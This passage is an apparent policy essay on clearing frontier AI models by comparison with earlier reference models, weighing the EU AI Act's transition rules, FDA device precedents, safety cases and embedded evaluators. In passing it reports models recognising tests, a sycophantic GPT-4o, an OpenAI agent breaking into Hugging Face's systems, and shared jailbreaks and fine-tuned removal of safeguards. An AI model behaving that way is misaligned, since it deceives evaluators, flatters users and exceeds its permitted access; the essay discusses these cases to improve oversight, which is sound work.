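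An old product can set the standard for a very different one. Manufacturers of small pumps that doctors thread into the heart through a blood vessel got them cleared as substantially equivalent to a type of pump used in heart-lung machines before 1976. When FDA finally reviewed that type, it found that the newer pumps differed significantly from the older ones and that there was too little evidence they were safe and effective (Mooghali, Rathi and colleagues, 2023, *Medical device risk (re)classification*). It then required premarket approval for the newer pumps.

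### The AI Act's transition dates

Article 111 of the EU's AI Act sets the rules for products already on the market. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, changed several of the article's dates but not the one for general-purpose models. The table follows the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*.

| Product | On the EU market before | What the provider must do |
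|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk system in a listed use, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Comply only if the design changes significantly after that date |
| High-risk system in a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 | Comply only if the design changes significantly after that date |
| High-risk system intended for public authorities | Whichever of the two dates above applies | Comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |
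| System that generates text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Mark its output as AI-generated by 2 December 2026 |

The Act's bans on certain practices apply to old systems as well as new ones.

General-purpose models therefore get a delay, whereas a private company's high-risk system can stay exempt permanently if its design doesn't change. The 2026 amendment also enlarged the exempt group. The cut-off for high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but it now moves with the date on which the high-risk rules start to apply. Lawmakers postponed the rules for listed uses by 16 months because technical standards were late, and this also exempted any system that reaches the market in that period.

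Developers may also have to do less to bring an old model into compliance than a new one. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) summarizes the Commission's position that developers need not retrain an old model, or make it unlearn data, where that isn't feasible. If they lack information about how they trained it, they have to disclose and justify the gap.

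### Old models as safe references

The Code of Practice has its own cut-off of 10 July 2025, the date its safety chapter was published. A model on the market before then can serve as a safe reference model even if the developer never put it through the Code's full process or sent the AI Office a Model Report. It must still meet the Code's other two conditions, which are sufficient visibility into the model and no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

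These conditions do little to separate well-tested models from poorly tested ones. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic tested in full, and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released without a system card, both came out before the cut-off. The Code presumes that each company has visibility into its own model. A developer that tested for few risks would also have few grounds to think the risks unacceptable. The safety margin required for missing information helps little, because the developer sets it.

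These references quickly went out of date for new frontier models. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the experts who led the drafting gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at the time. Anthropic's estimates for 2018 to 2024 imply that effective compute at the frontier grew nearly twelvefold a year. At that pace, a new frontier model would have had four times the effective compute of the July 2025 models by early February 2026 and about 33 times as much by December. A developer's next flagship would probably have scored too high on capability tests to count as similarly safe.

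The old references remain useful for smaller models, which later match earlier frontier models at lower cost. Suppose OpenAI releases a compact model in 2027 that matches o3 in biology and hacking. OpenAI could compare the new model with o3 and skip external evaluation for those risks, even though o3 might never have been through the Code's process.

Article 111 only partly closes this gap. If o3 is still on sale on 2 August 2027, OpenAI will have to make it comply with the Act, which includes assessing its systemic risks. If OpenAI retires it first, that assessment would presumably never happen. The retired model could apparently still serve as a reference, because the Code has a condition on when a reference model went on the market but does not require it to still be there.

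### What developers can gain from a cut-off

Companies can gain from releasing early under the EU's transition rules. A general-purpose model that reached the market on 1 August 2025 got two years to comply, while one released a day later had to comply immediately. The advantage is larger for high-risk systems. Under the 2026 regulation, a company that lawfully sells one unit before the cut-off can keep selling units of the same type and model with no new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. For example, a maker of hiring software could sell one copy in November 2027 and then thousands more of the same design under this exemption.

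These rules give developers a motive to release models before the deadline, but they don't show that any developer has acted on it. Release dates alone would be weak evidence, because frontier developers release models so often that some releases will fall just before any deadline. Internal plans showing that a company had shortened its testing to meet the date would be much stronger evidence.

The European Commission's guidelines count versions from one pretraining run as one model, which could delay a developer's duties under the AI Act. Suppose one company released a model in June 2025 and used reinforcement learning to make it far more capable in March 2026, when a rival released a newly pretrained model of equal ability. The rival would have to comply from the day of release. The first company could argue that it had until August 2027, 17 months longer, because its model was already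 on the market. That argument might fail, since the Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The same argument would not make the updated version a safe reference, because comparisons under the Code are between individual versions. A version released in March 2026 would need the full process even if its weights were derived from an older model's.

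The history of medical devices provides better evidence that companies will keep using an old category for as long as the regulator leaves it open. In the five years that GAO examined, manufacturers filed 342 submissions for high-risk devices through 510(k). Some manufacturers had no other predicate to cite, so the figure isn't evidence that they were avoiding premarket approval.

The Commission defines placing a model on the market as making it available in the EU for the first time, so continuing to sell access to an old model does not count as placing it on the market again. A developer can keep the old version for customers who want lower prices or fewer refusals, while the new one carries the full cost of compliance. This advantage ends in August 2027 for general-purpose models but has no end date for high-risk systems, where it can discourage improvement. A company that discovers bias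 in an exempt hiring system might make a small patch instead of redesigning it, because a redesign would bring the whole system under the Act.

Old devices stayed on sale despite known problems. Mooghali and colleagues found that 18 of the last 26 types had at least one recall in the two more serious classes before FDA made its final decision. There were 88 Class I recalls in all. Some of these products were life-saving and had no obvious substitute, so their continued sale doesn't prove that manufacturers were exploiting the exemption.

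### Open-weight models

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours. If it has published the weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep using and copying them. The AI Act gives developers of open models with systemic risk the same duties as developers of closed ones. But on 2 August 2027, the developer of an old open model can only assess it, document it, warn users and stop distributing it. These steps don't change the copies people have already downloaded, and anyone who has a copy can remove its safeguards with a little fine-tuning.

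EU lawmakers have accepted this limit in a related area. The 2026 regulation newly bans systems that generate intimate images without consent. Its explanation of the ban calls for corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider released the system, and mentions open-source releases.

Several companies could also use the same old open model as a reference for their new models, even though nobody had assessed it under the Code. An open model from before July 2025 might qualify if it were unusually well documented, but published weights alone would not give other companies the visibility that the Code requires.

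### The case for exempting old products

People come to depend on products that were lawful when they adopted them. According to Mooghali and colleagues, FDA let high-risk devices stay on sale after 1976 so that patients would not lose access to them. It faced the same problem with defibrillators in 2015. More than 40 recalls in three years had affected over two million of them, but removing them all could have led to deaths, so FDA gave manufacturers an extra 15 months to apply for approval. A hospital or power company that has built its software around one AI model would have a similar, though usually weaker, case for extra time.

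Fairness to developers is another reason. A company that trained a model in 2023 could not have known to keep the records that a 2025 law would require. This is a strong argument for excusing missing records but a much weaker one for excusing tests for dangerous capabilities, which the developer can still run today.

Regulators also have limited staff. According to Shapiro, FDA took 14 years just to classify the existing device types, although Hines and colleagues date the last of those decisions to 1988. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter expected it to cover 5 to 15 companies. If each had four older models on sale, the AI Office could receive up to 60 extra Model Reports, and its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began.

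Shapiro gives a further reason for letting old products serve as predicates. If every new device had needed a clinical trial while existing ones stayed on sale without proof, established manufacturers would have had an advantage over newcomers. Clearance by comparison reduced that advantage. The Code's exemption tends to favor established developers, because a company normally uses its own models as references. A developer that entered the market in 2026 has no model from before July 2025, so it must complete at least one full assessment that an older competitor might avoid.

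### Expiry dates, later assessment and limits on references

Congress chose to let high-risk devices already on the market stay on sale and be assessed later. The main weakness of this approach was that manufacturers lost nothing when assessment was delayed. The 1996 deadline applied to FDA, and when FDA missed it, the devices stayed on sale. Waiting also did not produce much better evidence. Mooghali and colleagues found that none of the final decisions on the last 26 device types relied on a newly conducted clinical study, although doctors had used many of the devices for decades.

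An exemption with an expiry date ends unless the developer acts, so delay no longer prolongs it. Article 111 comes close to this for general-purpose models, since the duties begin on 2 August 2027 whether or not the AI Office has examined the model. A stricter version would require the developer to complete a full assessment by that date or retire the model. Regulators could grant extensions where people depend on a product, as FDA did for defibrillators. The risk is that lawmakers move the date, as they did for high-risk systems in 2026.

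Barring unassessed models as references would be the least disruptive of these changes, because it would take nothing off the market. The AI Office could do it by removing one clause from the Code. It has to review the Code at least every two years, according to the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025). Developers would lose little, because any company that has followed the Code for a frontier release since August 2025 should by now have a fully assessed model to use instead.

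That change would leave the old models on sale, so closed models would still need an expiry date. An expiry date on open weights can stop the developer's distribution but not anyone else's. A later assessment would still be worthwhile, because the people defending hospitals and computer networks could learn from it what attackers can already do with the copies in circulation.

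## Is comparison a sound basis for clearing frontier models?

Even if regulators accepted only fully assessed models as references, clearing a later version by comparison would still rest on an argument with premises that could be false:

1. The reference model was acceptably safe when evaluators assessed it.
2. The new version is no riskier than the reference model.
3. Nothing outside the models has since made the same abilities more dangerous.
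4. The new version is therefore acceptably safe.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are exactly true. In practice "no riskier" includes a margin, so the reference model must be safer than the standard requires. If *L* is the highest acceptable risk and *m* is the margin, the reference model's risk must be no higher than *L* − *m*. Suppose a regulator accepts harmful answers to at most 5 percent of dangerous prompts and allows a margin of one point. A model at 4.5 percent passes its own assessment but makes a poor reference, because a new version at 5.4 percent could then pass the comparison.

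### Was the reference model safe?

An assessment can support later clearances only if it would probably have found a serious danger. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains that drug regulators can usually rely on their assessments because they know most of the ways a drug can injure people, such as by damaging the liver, and injuries are often common enough in trials to estimate the risk. Evaluators of frontier AI may be unable to list the possible harms, let alone assign them probabilities. The paper compares red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

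A danger missed in a full assessment does more damage when developers rely on that assessment to clear later versions. Suppose the assessment has a 20 percent chance of missing a danger that a whole family of models shares. If it misses the danger and the developer clears the next eleven versions by comparison, none of those comparisons will reveal it, because every version shares it. A second full assessment halfway through the series would cut the chance of missing the danger to 4 percent if its errors were independent of the first assessment's. The actual reduction would be smaller, since evaluators who use the same methods tend to miss the same things.

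Anderljung and colleagues propose a separate category for models in which evaluators find no severe risk but remain uncertain. The developer would watch such a model closely for perhaps 12 months before treating it as free of severe risk. A regulator could require the same wait before a model serves as a reference, but a developer that released monthly would have released a dozen newer versions by then.

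In device regulation, the reference product can have little evidence supporting it. Clinical Research News' *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices* (2026) describes an analysis of 1,357 FDA-authorized AI devices, only three of which had been tested for whether they improved patients' health. Rodrigo Gameiro, a physician studying biomedical informatics at Harvard, is now tracing the devices' predicates back to find out where the chains end.

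### Is the new version no riskier?

Evaluators can test this premise directly, although limited sample sizes and models that recognise tests make the results less reliable. But test scores leave out some things that affect risk, such as price. Suppose a large model succeeds at 8 percent of its attempts to break into a certain kind of server, and a smaller model from the same family succeeds at 5 percent but costs a tenth as much per attempt. The smaller model would pass a comparison on ability. Yet an attacker could make ten attempts with it for the price of one with the large model and, if the attempts were independent, have about a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

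Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment, as on the model itself. A new version that scores the same as the old one is riskier if the developer has stopped monitoring some of its users.

Evidence from actual use could fill some of these gaps, but frequent releases make it scarce. Carpenter and Ezell point out that regulators can pool the experience of thousands of patients with a hip implant because the patients all have essentially the same product. A model version sold for a month produces much less evidence. The regulator could add evidence from earlier versions, but only by assuming that they were similar enough to the new one, which is what the comparison is supposed to establish.

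### Has the world changed?

Comparing two versions cannot test the third premise, because a change in the world affects both. Suppose evaluators find in January that a model can spot flaws in hospital software, but judge the risk acceptable because few attackers could exploit them. In May someone publishes a free tool that exploits these flaws. The June version scores the same as the January one and passes the comparison, although both are now more dangerous.

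Changes can also reduce risk. Anderljung and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge a capability by how much it adds to what people could do without the model, and consider society's defences. If hospitals repair their software, the same score becomes less worrying. A strict comparison would not account for that either, and might block a version that had become harmless to release.

Comparing every version with one fixed reference limits drift, but it relies on the original judgement, which gets older with each release. Rerunning the old tests doesn't update that judgement, because someone has to reconsider what an attacker could now do with a model that gets a given score. The regular lightweight reassessments that Anderljung and colleagues recommend would partly do this. They estimate the deployed model's current risk, given new ways of enhancing it, instead of checking whether its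 scores have changed. If the model is now in a higher risk category, the developer tightens its safeguards, and should have the legal and technical means to withdraw the model quickly.

### What comparison saves

Comparison is most valuable when a full assessment would delay a safety fix. Suppose attackers find a general jailbreak and the developer trains a fix in two days. If a full assessment takes 20 business days, the developer must either leave the vulnerable version in use for another four weeks or withdraw it. A comparison could show in a day or two that the fix stops the attack, that other refusals still work and that dangerous abilities have not increased.

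Comparison also frees evaluators for harder work. At 20 working days each, one team can complete about twelve full assessments in a year of 240 working days. If only three of a developer's twelve releases are major and need full assessments, and the other nine need two-day comparisons, the team spends 60 days on the major releases and 18 on the rest. That leaves 162 days for uplift studies or tests for abilities that earlier models lacked. The saving is large because most of the cost of approval regulation comes from the experiments a company must run, not from the regulator's decision, as Carpenter and Ezell note.

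Smaller models in an assessed family are another good use, provided that the evaluators take the lower price into account.

### Where comparison fits badly

Comparison can't clear releases that are meant to be much more capable than earlier models. This limits how much review it saves, but it is also a protection, as long as the regulator doesn't widen the margin to let those releases through. The regulator would face strong pressure to widen it, because a developer that fails the comparison waits weeks longer than a competitor that passes. Comparison is also harder because frontier models have no bounded intended use.

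Medical devices also have few users who try to make them fail, whereas people who want to misuse a model look for weaknesses the tests did not cover and share what they find. A single attack can work against every version that uses the same safeguards, so a record of many cleared versions is much weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

Rare but severe harms pose the most serious difficulty, because complaints and recalls would come too late to correct a wrong clearance. Carpenter and Ezell generally favour learning from regulatory experience but concede that the worst outcomes could be hard to recover from.

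Full assessments use many of the same tests as comparison, so they also have problems with attackers and rare harms. A critic who thinks no available test can find these dangers has reason to reject both methods. The objection specific to comparison is that it gives evaluators fewer chances to notice something they had not thought of or to reconsider an old judgement.

### Would an "FDA for AI" use comparison?

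Research on FDA as a model for AI regulation has mostly covered how it approves drugs and high-risk devices. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), based partly on interviews with 20 experts, comes closest to recommending the FDA approach. The institute, a British research body, found that foundation models are at least as complex as FDA's highest-risk class of device, and more novel. It wants developers to prove a model's safety to a regulator before wide release, with audits by third parties.

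The Ada Lovelace Institute does not recommend 510(k) as a template for clearing frontier models. It lists "false similarity risks" among FDA's weaknesses, because predicate creep can leave a new device with an unsuitable comparator. For changes after approval, it suggests that developers document the modifications they plan or can foresee, and that significant changes could trigger further audits or red-teaming. This would let regulators review small updates more lightly, but only after they had approved the model on its own evidence.

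*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the American research organisation AI Now Institute, is more doubtful that the approach suits general-purpose models. The institute thinks FDA's methods transfer best to particular applications, where a regulator can check whether a product works for its purpose. It sees "potentially intractable challenges" in applying them to the underlying models, such as identifying all possible harms in advance, and suggests looking at how financial regulators handle systemic risk. The report takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency.

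The AI Now Institute values the FDA partly because the need for approval makes companies produce knowledge. Drug companies learned more about how their products worked because they could not sell them without evidence. Clearing a model by comparing it to an earlier one weakens that incentive, since the main attraction of comparison is that developers can produce less new evidence. A regulator that cleared most releases this way would save money but learn less about the technology.

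Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's power to refuse approval. They find that it fits frontier AI poorly at present, because developers and customers can modify a model in so many ways that the regulated product is hard to define, and because regulators may not see every test or even know about every model. They add that a new model with properties similar or identical to an existing one might not count as a new system for regulatory purposes. Comparison would then decide whether a version needed approval at all, which would make a mistaken finding of similarity even more serious.

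Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval regulation is impossible. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, alongside advances in statistics and pharmacology. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable and urges "earnest consideration" of approval for frontier AI, though it lists steps that should come first. The drug industry has a poor record of keeping promises to do later tests, which a regulator might be tempted to accept in return for clearing versions quickly. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

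The current US administration has rejected a licensing agency. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) quotes Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House adviser on AI, telling the Financial Times on 3 July that "there will not be an FDA for AI." He argued that a central agency would slow progress by making developers hire lawyers before every release. A few weeks earlier, though, the government had held back GPT-5.6 and forced Anthropic to pull the latest version of its Mythos model. It had published no test that developers could use to show that a new version deserved quicker treatment.

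### Four alternatives

A regulator could avoid relying on comparison by assessing every version in full, assessing the developer instead of the model, requiring an up-to-date safety case, or placing evaluators inside the company. The ratings in the table are judgements, not measurements.

| Approach | Cost | Speed of release | Resistance to drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a fixed reference | Low for each version | Days | Good on what the tests measure |
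| Full assessment of every version | Very high | About a month | Strong, if the standard stays the same |
| Periodic assessment of the developer | Moderate, and shared by all its releases | No delay between assessments | Strong for procedures, weak for models |
| Safety case kept up to date | High at first, then moderate | Days to weeks, depending on the change | Good if someone outside challenges it |
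| Embedded evaluators | High and continuous | Little delay | Potentially strong, but untested |

Fully assessing every version is the simplest rule and the hardest to evade, but frequent deadlines can make the assessments shallow. Anthropic said this happened when it tested every three months. A regulator might get better protection from four thorough assessments a year than from twelve hurried ones.

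Bank supervision is the best-known example of assessing the company instead of each product. An AI examiner would check whether the developer ran the tests it had promised, who could stop a release, and how staff responded to incidents. The developer could release new versions between visits without separate clearance. Carpenter and Ezell report that US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that regulators see hundreds or thousands of indicators for each bank every quarter. They find no similar level of oversight in frontier AI. A dozen AI developers would need far fewer examiners. However, even a well-run company can release a bad version, and OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o went through the company's normal process.

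A safety case has to give evidence for each step of its argument. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon because the model lacks certain knowledge and its filters block the relevant requests. If the developer then compresses the weights, the evidence about knowledge probably still holds, but the filters and refusals have to be tested again. If the developer adds a tool for ordering laboratory supplies, it has to reconsider the whole claim. A safety case therefore directs effort to whatever the update has affected, and comparing versions can supply some of the new evidence. But the developer may patch the argument a little with each release until it no longer supports the conclusion. A reviewer who reads only the latest patch could miss this, just as one who compares only the latest two versions could miss changes that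 build up over several releases.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work at a developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving this access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and uses company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions but can require it to redact certain sensitive findings.

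OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

The main advantage of these evaluators over comparison is that they can see what happens between releases. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Comparing two released versions would have missed it for the same reason. Apollo benefits from this argument because it has become an embedded evaluator itself, but the point about timing still holds. Evaluators on site could also keep the running list of changes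 that a cumulative trigger needs.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. It acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

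SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too little independence, and any authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges argues that rules like those for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced the terms. The promise not to veto publication answers part of the complaint, but it doesn't give METR the power to stop a release.

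Evaluators' standards could also drift, because people who see every small change as it happens may come to regard each one as normal. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A repeatable test against a fixed reference would help, because its result doesn't depend on what the evaluators are used to.

### Terms that both sides could accept

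Apart from full assessment of every version, each alternative still needs some way to decide when a new version requires more testing. A defender of comparison wants that decision to be quick, and a critic wants to be sure that it can't hide a growing danger. They could both accept comparison as a way of sorting releases if it met these conditions:

- The reference model has passed a recent full assessment with room to spare, including tests of a copy without safeguards.
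- Every later version faces that same reference, and no version cleared by comparison can become a reference.
- Comparison is unavailable for a version with new tools, new kinds of users or a material rise in dangerous ability.
- The tests cover refusals and behaviour as well as capability, and uncertainty counts against the new version.
- Before each clearance, a reviewer confirms that the threats considered in the full assessment have not changed.
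- Someone outside the company sees the full record of changes and can refuse clearance.
- If the reference model turns out to be unsafe, every clearance that relied on it is suspended until the developer has retested the version.

The last condition is impossible to enforce once a developer publishes a model's weights. A critic could therefore reasonably insist on a full assessment before any open release, even if the model had already passed a comparison for use on the developer's own servers.

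The two sides would still disagree about how often comparison wrongly clears a version, but regulators could measure this. They could randomly choose 60 versions cleared by comparison, drawn from several developers, and have independent evaluators assess each one in full. If all 60 passed, the rule of three would put the rate of wrong clearances below about 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If three failed, the true rate could be as high as 12 percent, and the critic would have good grounds for demanding narrower limits. At 20 working days per assessment, the exercise would take 1,200 team-days, or a year's work for five evaluation teams. It would not count dangers that full assessments also miss, but it would show how much safety regulators give up by accepting a comparison instead.
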